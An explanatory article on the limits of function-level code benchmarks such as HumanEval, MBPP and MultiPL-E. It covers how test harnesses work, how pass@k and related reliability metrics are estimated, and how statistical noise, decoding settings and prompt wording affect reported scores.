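# Limits of function-level code benchmarks: HumanEval, pass@k and MultiPL-E

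## What HumanEval contains and how a test run works

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that researchers use to measure how well large language models write code. OpenAI released it in July 2021 alongside Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes both. Each problem asks the model to write one standalone function. A program then calls the function on a handful of inputs, and the function counts as correct only if every result matches the expected one. A set of such tasks is called a function-level benchmark. Google published another, MBPP, the following month. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated both benchmarks into 18 more programming languages, choosing them because they were among the most widely used.

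Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval* lists five fields for each problem: an identifier, the function's name, a prompt, a reference solution and unit tests. The model receives only the prompt, which contains the function's signature (the line naming the function and its inputs) and its docstring (a description in ordinary English that Python programmers put directly below the signature). Many docstrings include doctests, which are example calls with their results. The reference solution is the answer supplied with the benchmark. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, each of which calls the function on a given input and compares the result with the expected one.

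### One problem, from prompt to verdict

Problem 18, in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is about counting how often one string occurs inside another. With the description reworded and two of the three doctests dropped, the prompt looks like this:

```python
def how_many_times(string: str, substring: str) -> int:
    """ Return the number of positions in string at which
    substring begins. Matches may overlap.
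    >>> how_many_times('aaaa', 'aa')
    3
    """
```

The model continues this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different function on every attempt. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Each piece of code the model generates for a problem is called a completion, and a run usually collects several per problem. The example in *human eval*, the code OpenAI published for running the tests, collects 200 per problem, or 32,800 for the whole set.

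Sampling does not automatically stop at the end of a function. When Cassano and colleagues gave the model InCoder only the signature of a function named `mean`, it generated code for the mean, the variance, the standard deviation and several more functions. To remove such extra code, Chen and colleagues cut each completion at the first "stop sequence", which for Python is a line break followed directly by `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or `#`. The body of a Python function is indented, so any of these at the left margin means that the function is over. A helper function nested inside the body is also indented, so it is not cut.

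Suppose the completion is the single line `return string.count(substring)`, which uses Python's built-in counting method. The harness (the software that prompts the model, extracts its code, runs the tests and computes the score) then builds a program from it. The copy of OpenAI's script on Hugging Face simply joins the prompt, the completion, the tests and a last line that starts the tests, then runs the result in a separate process under a time limit. Problem 18 has four tests. The table shows their expected results beside the results of two wrong functions, one that uses the built-in method and one that is the reference solution with a `+ 1` missing from its loop.

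| String | Substring | Expected | Built-in `count` | Reference without `+ 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `x` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `xyxyxyx` | `x` | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| `cacacacac` | `cac` | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| `john doe` | `john` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The built-in method skips overlapping matches, so it finds two where there are four. The assertion, the Python statement that makes the comparison, then raises an error. The program halts before the fourth test, and the script records "failed". The only other possible records are "passed" and "timed out", so the solution gets no partial credit for the three tests it would pass.

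This completion fails the doctest in the prompt, where the built-in method returns 2, but the harness does not run doctests, which are there to guide the model. The hidden tests sometimes repeat what the prompt already shows. For instance, the only unit test for problem 34 repeats the example in its docstring.

A crash has the same effect as a wrong answer. Cassano and colleagues print a Codex completion for problem 136, where the task is to find the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list. When the list has no negative numbers, the completion substitutes Python's empty value `None` and then crashes when it takes the maximum of `None`. One of the docstring's examples is such a list.

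Running code that nobody has read is risky, since it might delete files or open network connections. Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with an emulated machine and a firewall. The public script only disables a list of dangerous Python functions before running the code, and a comment in it warns that this is not a security sandbox. OpenAI ships the script with the line that executes the code commented out, so that users read the warning before enabling it.

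Codex continued a file, but current chat models answer requests, so harnesses have changed. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, from a collection of evaluations published by the British government, starts each prompt with an instruction to implement the function and reply with code only. EvalScope's *HumanEval*, another current version, gives the same kind of instruction and extracts the code from a formatted code block if the reply contains one. If a model writes a sentence before a correct function, the result is a syntax error unless the harness removes that sentence. EvalScope also sets a default limit of four seconds per problem, so a correct function fails if it runs too slowly.

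The harness uses the passes and failures to compute pass@k. This is the estimated chance that at least one of k completions for a problem passes all of its tests, averaged over the problems.

### Why execution replaced text comparison

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. It takes little compute and needs neither tests nor a sandbox, but a programming problem has many correct solutions and the reference is only one of them.

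A measure of text shared with the reference solution would presumably rank three of Codex's incorrect completions for problem 31 above a correct one. The problem is to decide whether a number is prime. The reference solution returns `False` for anything below 2 and then tries possible divisors in a loop. Of the eight completions that Chen and colleagues print, three consist of essentially that loop without the opening check, so they return `True` for 1 and fail. Another completion treats 2 and 3 separately and then tries divisors in steps of six. It passes, although it looks little like the reference.

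Chen and colleagues checked this more systematically by computing BLEU scores for all the HumanEval completions of their largest Codex model and plotting right and wrong completions separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean more working programs. The published plots are thin evidence because they cover only four randomly chosen problems, but Austin, Odena and colleagues also found little correlation, using a different model and different problems, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced MBPP. Part of their explanation is that renaming a program's variables lowers its textual overlap with the reference solution without changing its behaviour.

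Ren, Guo and colleagues tried to improve text comparison by adapting BLEU to programming languages in *CodeBLEU* (2020), which they evaluated by its agreement with human graders. Plain BLEU also agreed closely with the graders, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.97 on three tasks. However, a grader's opinion of code can differ from the result of running it, since a missing `+ 1` is easy to overlook. A later measure, CodeBERTScore, uses a language model to compute numerical representations of two programs and then compares them. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) reports a statistically significant but weak correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests, but describes the score as useful for estimating how much editing separates two programs.

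Chen and colleagues also justified evaluating code with tests on the grounds that programmers do the same. Some teams write the tests before the code, and most require new code to pass tests before adding it to a project.

Checking programs by running them requires someone to write tests, and the result covers only the inputs that person thought of. If a test is sound, failing it proves a program wrong, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove it right. A wrong program that passes every test supplied is a false pass. The method also works only for output that can be run. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to write docstrings for existing code, they had no automatic way to check the results and graded 1,640 of them by hand.

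### MBPP and its visible tests

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) contains 974 problems, which Google collected from an internal pool of crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. For each problem, a worker wrote a description (usually one sentence), a function that solves it, and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. Austin and colleagues tagged a random 100 problems and found that 58% were mathematical, 43% involved lists, and 19% involved strings (a problem could have several tags).

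The important difference from HumanEval is that an original MBPP prompt contains the description followed by the same three assertions that decide whether the completion passes. There is no signature, so the model has to get the function's name from the assertions, and it can get the answers from them too. One problem is to recognise Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Only one of its three assertions uses a number in the sequence, 383, and the model produced a function that returns `True` for 383 and `False` for everything else.

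Austin and colleagues considered such cases rare, with some reason. When they showed the model one assertion instead of three, it solved only three fewer problems out of 500, so it cannot have relied on the assertions much. But this result is for one model from 2021, and a later model that makes better use of its prompt could still rely on them more. Cassano and colleagues argue that hidden tests are significantly better. For their version of MBPP, they removed the assertions from the prompt and added a signature to specify the function's name. Inspect Evals' *MBPP* still includes the test cases in the prompt. Two MBPP scores may therefore come from different tasks, and a reader has to check which prompt each evaluation used before comparing them.

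Crowd-sourcing also let in some poor problems. One asks for the number of squares in a rectangle without further detail. Austin and colleagues checked part of the set by hand, fixed vague descriptions and faulty tests, and kept 426 problems (Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)* gives 427 for the released version). On a hundred problems that exist in both forms, their largest model solved 63 in the original wording and 79 after the edits. About two of the sixteen extra problems had not been edited, so a little of the gain is luck, but most of it came from the edits, since the model was the same.

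### Why OpenAI wrote the problems by hand

OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote the HumanEval problems themselves because Codex might have reproduced answers to existing exercises from its training data. That data came from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, which hosts many such answers. Chen and colleagues mention more than ten repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Those problems formed part of APPS, a benchmark that other researchers had just proposed.

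Writing new problems helps prevent a model from copying solutions it saw in training, but it helps less when the model has seen similar problems. HumanEval's tasks include finding the greatest common divisor and testing whether a number is prime, which any collection of beginners' code will contain in some form. Chen and colleagues wrote that writing problems by hand did not guarantee that they were novel.

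Chen and colleagues write that the HumanEval problems "assess language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms, and simple mathematics", and that some are comparable to simple software interview questions. The problems vary considerably in difficulty. A single completion from the largest Codex model had a 90% chance of passing when the task was to add one to every number in a list, but a 0.5% chance when it was to decode a string whose letters had been rotated in groups of three. They expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve a larger share of the problems than that model did. The dataset does not record which skills each problem tests, so a score cannot show whether a model is weak at algorithms or misreads English.

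A score from such a run depends on which problems are in the set, how many wrong programs the tests catch, which metric turns passes and failures into a percentage, and whether the problems were in the model's training data. Only the last of these can change while the benchmark's files stay the same. According to Hugging Face's card for HumanEval, OpenAI published the problems on GitHub, so later collections of GitHub code are likely to include them.

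## How pass@k is calculated and what it measures

For each problem, the harness counts how many completions passed. Suppose a completion for a problem passes with probability p. Then k independent completions all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of that probability over all problems. For k = 1, it is the share of completions that pass.

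Since p is unknown, researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of completions. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues generated exactly k completions per problem and checked whether any of them passed. With this method, each problem contributes only a yes or a no, so the score can change a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 completions per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

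### Counting the draws that contain no correct completion

Let n be the number of completions for a problem and c the number that passed. Imagine drawing k of the n completions at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A draw contains no correct completion only if all k come from the n − c that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) such draws. The remaining draws contain at least one correct completion, so the estimate for the problem is

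```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

If three of ten completions passed and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five completions, and 21 of them include only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. If fewer than k completions failed, every set of k includes at least one that passed, so the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated runs equals the true value. Any five of the ten completions are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The fraction 21/252 is an average over all 252 groups of five, and since each group has the right expected value, the average does too.

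With n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits, and dividing numbers of that size can cause rounding errors. Most of the factors cancel, however, which leaves a product with one factor per correct completion:

```
1 − (1 − k/(n−c+1)) × (1 − k/(n−c+2)) × … × (1 − k/n)
```

In the example the factors are 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10. Their product is 0.083, and the estimate is again 0.917. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an equivalent version that adds logarithms instead of multiplying.

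The derivation requires the n completions to be independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which n is the number of test cases run on a single program. A program that passes seven of ten tests would then have a pass@5 of 1, even though it is incorrect and is the only program generated.

### Why the plug-in formula gives scores that are too low

The "plug-in" formula skips the counting and uses the observed pass rate c/n as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. If the true p is 0.3, then 0.832 is correct and the counting method's 0.917 is too high. But three passes out of ten is only one of the results such a model could produce.

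Over many runs with p = 0.3, the plug-in formula averages 0.760, while the unbiased estimator averages 0.832. Because (1 − p)^k is curved, unlucky runs lower the plug-in score more than lucky runs raise it. With three passes, the plug-in estimate of the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.168. With two passes it rises by 0.160, but with four it falls by only 0.090.

Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. They also point out that generating more completions can by itself raise the plug-in score, which makes the score a poor basis for comparing models. The difference is minor when n is large and k is small. For example, if 50 of 200 completions pass, pass@10 is 0.944 by the plug-in formula and 0.948 by the unbiased one. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) calls the unbiased estimator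 standard in code generation benchmarks. That estimator still needs enough completions to be stable, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an n of two to four times k.

### The Codex results and the choice of temperature

In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one completion per problem. With 100 completions it solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table. Chen and colleagues also trained a second version, Codex-S, on correct standalone functions, which resemble HumanEval's tasks more than ordinary GitHub files do. Codex-S solved 37.7% with one completion and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues described repeated sampling as a surprisingly effective way to solve difficult problems. On the rotated-string problem, each completion has only a 0.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 100 passes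 is 39%.

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the completions more varied, which helps with pass@100 because only one of the 100 completions has to be correct.

Raising the temperature can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100, as two invented problems show. On the easy one, the model's most likely approach is correct, and raising the temperature lowers the chance that a completion passes from 95% to 80%. On the hard one, the most likely approach is wrong, and raising the temperature increases the chance from 0.1% to 5%. Average pass@1 falls from about 48% to 43%. Pass@100 stays at practically 100% on the easy problem and rises from 10% to 99% on the hard one. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so all 100 completions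 would be the same and generating more than one would not help.

For Codex-S, Chen and colleagues used temperature 0 for pass@1 and temperature 1 for pass@100. At temperature 0.8, its pass@1 was only 32.2%. A pass@1 and a pass@100 reported side by side may therefore come from different temperatures, and a user who has to fix one temperature in advance cannot get both scores.

### The perfect selector behind pass@k

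Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already has the unit tests choose the best of k completions. A pass@100 of 77.5% therefore does not mean that a programmer who generates 100 completions ends up with a correct function 77.5% of the time, because someone still has to find the correct one. Someone using an autocomplete tool has no such tests and wants to see one suggestion.

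They therefore tried to choose without tests, by picking the completion whose tokens had the highest average log probability under the model. Codex-S then solved 44.5% of the problems, up from 37.7% with a single completion, an improvement only about a sixth as large as the oracle's. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than picking at random, presumably because every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short code.

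Selecting completions with visible tests can work much better. Each problem description in APPS, a benchmark that includes contest problems, contains three example inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 completions per problem and kept those that passed all three examples, if any did. On the introductory problems, this raised the chance that a single completion was correct from 4.1% to 22.8%. Pass@1000, which assumes a perfect selector, was 25.0%. For a programmer who can write a few good examples, a large k is therefore more realistic than the HumanEval figures suggest.

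Where no such examples exist, the gap can be wide. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined repeated answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At least one sampled answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but submitting the most common answer solved only about 43%.

An imperfect checker also limits how often a system can submit a correct completion, however many samples it draws. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct completion and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the system submits one of the accepted completions at random. By Iyengar's formula, the chance that this completion is correct approaches p / (p + f(1 − p)) as the number of samples grows. For a hard problem with p = 1% and a checker with f = 10%, the limit is about 9%, whereas pass@1000 is over 99.99%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024)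 argues that any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers imposes such a limit. Unit tests are also imperfect checkers, since they pass some incorrect completions.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Pass@1 assumes no selector, but it doesn't distinguish consistent models from erratic ones. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem in half of its attempts.

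| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Chance that all ten attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Allowing ten attempts does not raise the consistent model's score. The erratic model fails all ten attempts at a problem with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, and it succeeds in all ten just as rarely. Which model is better depends on the use. If the user can reliably recognise a correct answer, the erratic model will almost always produce one within ten attempts. Otherwise, the consistent model has the advantage that its user can learn which tasks to give it.

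Real models lie between the two. If every HumanEval problem had been equally hard for the largest Codex model, its pass@1 of 28.8% would imply a pass@10 of 97%, but the measured figure was 46.8%. Iyengar found a similar gap on MATH, where an average success rate of 27% would give 96% in ten tries if the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. So pass@k can't be worked out from a published pass@1 and has to be calculated from the counts for each problem.

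### Metrics that reward reliability

The last column of the table shows a separate metric, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a problem succeed. Its estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), is the fraction of possible draws of k attempts that contain only successes. The metric is now common in evaluations of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues and describe it as a measure of whether success is reproducible, whereas pass@k measures whether retries can make a task succeed.

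The pass^k estimator can mislead when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Pass@8 is then 100% and pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. With n = 10 and k = 8, the estimator can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so most single runs of ten trials give a value far from 17%, even though the average over many runs is correct.

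Pass@k and pass^k rank current models very differently on Thinkingbox, a 2026 benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. The benchmark calculates pass^20 with a plug-in formula whose curvature biases the estimate upward, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

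The drop is also large for programming. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. A Princeton project on agent reliability also found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it tested, and only small improvements in reliability over 24 months in which accuracy climbed steadily. Most papers on agents run each task only once, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), so their evaluations cannot detect such a gap.

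Both metrics require choosing k. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an unrelated paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, instead propose plotting a curve of Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the completions are correct. For the consistent model, Cover@τ is 50% at every τ above zero, while for the erratic model it is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero beyond that.

They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at reliability τ. For k = 1, the weight is the same at every reliability. For k = 10, about 65% of the weight is on reliabilities below 10%, so pass@10 mostly measures whether a model can solve a problem at all. The choice of threshold can change how methods rank. In one experiment on integration problems, a training method called GRPO had the best pass@1 and the best coverage at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.8 two other methods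 had coverage about seven points higher.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, instead recommend average accuracy over all attempts, with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty. Their method, Bayes@N, starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the results. For a problem with three passes in ten attempts, the estimated success rate is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.33. Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as the plain average, but it also gives each score a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. If two models' intervals overlap, the evaluator declares no winner.

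In tests with eleven models on four mathematics competitions, Bayes@N needed fewer attempts per problem than pass@k to reach a stable ranking. It needed about 27 instead of 49 on one competition and 44 instead of 70 on another. The comparison somewhat favors Bayes@N, because the reference ranking orders models by their average accuracy after 80 attempts. The results are good evidence that pass@k is a noisy way to rank models by average accuracy, but they don't show that models should be ranked that way. For the two invented models, Bayes@N would correctly produce a tie but show none of the differences between them.

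### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k at large k to debate whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. In the kind of reinforcement learning they study, the model generates answers, a program checks them against a known result or runs unit tests, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

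Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view by comparing models before and after such training. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the original models caught up as k reached the tens or hundreds and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about nine points at k = 128. The pattern was similar for code, including on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests to the two benchmarks. In the terms of the invented example, training moved the models from erratic towards consistent, but they no longer solved some problems that the originals could. Nearly all the problems that a trained model solved were ones the original could also solve.

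Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k counts lucky answers, because a model can reason badly about a mathematics problem and still arrive at the right number. When they counted only correct answers backed by correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the original for every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Dragoi and colleagues make a related point about a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, where the original model got every problem right after thousands of tries.

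Lucky answers probably explain only part of the result. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in a school mathematics benchmark, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on another language model to judge the reasoning, and they found little or no advantage for the trained model on some other benchmarks. The objection is also weaker for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of unit tests by luck.

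The disagreement is partly about what counts as being able to solve a problem. If one attempt in 500 succeeds and nobody can pick it out, a programmer can't use it. That success still matters to someone who wants to train the model further, because training can only reinforce successes that occur.

Other experiments suggest that the answer varies with the model and the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves crossed on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one, and both trained models stayed ahead on a logic puzzle. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained model's lead grew with k for agents using tools.

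That paper and its predecessors mostly compare curves. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings between such curves could be due to chance. The test required strong evidence that the trained model was ahead of its original at some small k and behind it at some larger k. Only one of nine public models run with the usual limits on response length met this standard, and it did so narrowly. With a much higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two small trained models fell behind their originals between k = 11 and k = 63. For two larger trained models, the evidence did not establish a loss.

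The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. The original model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. When the original success rate is low, such a collapse barely affects pass@1 but sharply lowers pass@k at large k. For example, a problem with a 1% success rate has a pass@256 of 92%, which drops to 2.5% if training cuts the success rate to 0.01%. Yue and colleagues were right that training can make a model stop solving problems it could solve before, but this doesn't always happen, and the losses aren't spread evenly over the hard problems.

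Yang also found that the limit on response length can reverse a comparison. On 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, two trained models beat the original model at k = 1, and neither fell measurably behind it at larger k. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, both were significantly worse than the original at every k up to 64. A response that stops before the code is finished counts as a failure, and the shorter limit cut off half of the original model's responses but 61% to 82% of the trained models'.

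## How much a difference between two scores means

HumanEval has 164 problems, so with one completion per problem, each problem is worth 0.61 percentage points. A model that solves 156 of them scores 95.1%, and one that solves 152 scores 92.7%. Even if the models are equally good, chance or differences in the harness can produce a gap of that size.

### Two sources of chance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of random error. One comes from the choice of problems. If OpenAI had written another 164 of the same kind, a model would have solved a slightly different share. The other comes from the completions, since a model can pass a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

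The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the one that an unlimited supply of such problems would give. For a score s on N problems with one completion each, it is

```
√( s × (1 − s) / N )
```

The standard error on 164 problems is 1.7 percentage points at a score of 95% and 3.9 points at 50%. If the model gives the same answer every time, all of this error comes from the choice of problems. Otherwise, it also includes random variation in the model's answers, and generating more completions per problem reduces only that part.

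The consistent and erratic models from the discussion of pass@k are the two extremes. Both have a pass@1 of 50% and, with one completion per problem, a standard error of 3.9 points. With 200 completions per problem, the erratic model's error falls to 0.3 points, because it is equally likely to solve every problem and its score varies only through the random sampling of completions. The consistent model's error stays at 3.9 points, because its score depends entirely on which problems are in the set. Someone who cares only about these 164 problems can ignore that error. Wang argues that most evaluations treat the problems as a sample of a broader ability, in which case the error has to be counted.

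Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, calculated as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a small set and a score near 100%. For a model that passes 163 of the 164 problems, the interval would extend to 100.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for fewer than a few hundred problems. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives it compares, cannot exceed 100%. For 156 passes, it runs from 90.7% to 97.5%, while the usual method gives 91.8% to 98.4%.

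### Comparing two models problem by problem

Two models are usually tested on the same problems, and problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Comparing the results problem by problem therefore removes much of the error that comes from the choice of problems. Suppose the models with 156 and 152 passes both solved the same 150 problems, so only the first model solved another six and only the second solved another two.

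McNemar's test uses only the eight problems on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of the eight would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two is

```
2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.29
```

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways the first model can win six, seven or eight of the eight problems. Doubling their sum includes the equally uneven splits in the second model's favour. The result is called a p-value, and researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05 before they call a difference significant. Here, the p-value for a gap of 2.4 points is far above 0.05.

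Even if the second model had solved nothing that the first one missed, the split would be four to zero and p would be 0.125. A split of five to zero gives 0.06, and six to zero gives 0.03. With one completion per problem, a lead of fewer than six problems, or 3.7 points, can therefore never be significant by this test. No model can score significantly higher than one that has passed 159 problems, because only five remain.

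Larger gaps can also fall short of statistical significance. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tried 27 versions of the prompt on HumanEval+ with five OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini scored 79.3% when they asked for the code in JSON, a structured data format. It scored 73.2% when they also told it to act as a senior developer and stressed that the task was important. The difference is ten problems. The odds ratio they report implies that 18 problems passed only with the first prompt and eight only with the second, which gives a p-value of 0.076.

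An evaluator can detect smaller differences between two models by pairing their results, which means comparing them problem by problem, and by averaging over several completions. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, Wang calculates that the evaluator needs a gap of 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points when pairing averages over many completions. Wang notes that many comparisons in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are not significant by the report's own method, which used unpaired intervals of about 7 points either side.

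### Decoding and code extraction

None of these calculations includes error from the harness. Before testing InCoder in other programming languages, Cassano and colleagues tried to reproduce its published Python scores. They matched the HumanEval score exactly, but measured 15.5% on MBPP, where InCoder's developers had reported 19.4%. They note that they added function signatures to the prompts, and that they averaged 200 completions per problem while InCoder's developers generated one. They suspect that using a single completion inflated the original score.

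Neither difference explains much of the nearly four-point gap between the two measurements of the same model. Using a single completion makes a score noisier, but at the same temperature it gives the right result on average. A signature gives the model more information, so it should have raised the new score.

Cassano and colleagues also observed that pass@1 stabilized at about 20 completions per problem. Many evaluations use only one, with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Greedy decoding removes most of the variation between runs, but the result then depends on a single completion per problem, which a small change to the prompt can alter. Some models don't allow temperature 0. For example, Jadhav and colleagues had to run OpenAI's o3-mini at temperature 1. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by the developers of a 30-billion-parameter model, falls between these approaches, with four completions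 at temperature 0.2.

Some researchers choose the settings after seeing the scores. According to Cassano and colleagues, the developers of the CodeGen model tried three temperatures and published the best result. *No Second Run* gives the best result for Google's Gemma, whose scores depended on the prompt. Picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the published figure on average, even if the settings make no real difference.

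How the code is extracted can matter much more. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tested 16 mostly small models on HumanEval in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. Several models wrote code that would have worked except for stray Unicode characters, which Python rejected as syntax errors, so the researchers stripped these characters before running the tests. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model can solve the problem, but a programmer who pasted the original code into a file would have got the error. Jadhav and colleagues report a similar problem with JSON, where models often escape line breaks twice and almost every solution fails unless the harness corrects this.

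Formatting still seems to affect some of the scores that Sassella and colleagues publish. Qwen3-4B passed 93.3% of problems with one completion, but the larger Qwen3-8B passed 80.1%. Ministral-3-8B passed 25.1% with one completion and 80.5% with eight. The standard errors of the three single-completion scores are below two points, so the choice of problems cannot explain these differences. A model that can solve the problems but often formats its answers badly would produce Ministral's pattern, but so would a model that solves them inconsistently.

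The same doubt applies to o3-mini, which scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and averaged 88.6% across the prompts that asked for JSON. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed output format complements the model's hidden reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the harness failed to find the code in unformatted replies.

### Prompt wording

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% in that study and GPT-4o scored 79.3%. Across all 27 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranged from 84.8% to 90.9% and GPT-4o from 75.0% to 87.8%, so some choices of prompts could reverse their order. But part of each range is due to chance. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would alone spread 27 scores over about six points, which is as wide as GPT-4.1's range.

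In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) changed the problem descriptions in HumanEval and in 1,055 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran ten models with greedy decoding. GPT-5-mini wrote up to three altered versions of each problem, 3,651 in total. A second model checked them, and three researchers reviewed a sample of 100.

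HumanEval's problem 5, for example, asks for a function `intersperse` that inserts a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. One altered version asks only for a function that inserts the number into the list. Another makes the description vaguer and renames the function `place_between`. The last contains typos and broken formatting. The tests stayed the same. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in points.

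| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing errors and broken formatting | −1.1 | −0.4 |

(The −1.1 is the average of the paper's results for the ten models; its text gives −1.5.)

The first row is weak evidence of fragility. The tests still enforce the missing requirement, so a model can fail by doing what the new prompt asks. The second row is stronger evidence because the task has not changed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% on the original problems and 96.3% when only the description was reworded, but 89.0% when the names changed too. Akli and colleagues interpret sensitivity to names as a sign that models use the names to retrieve memorised solutions, but a descriptive name also helps to explain the task.

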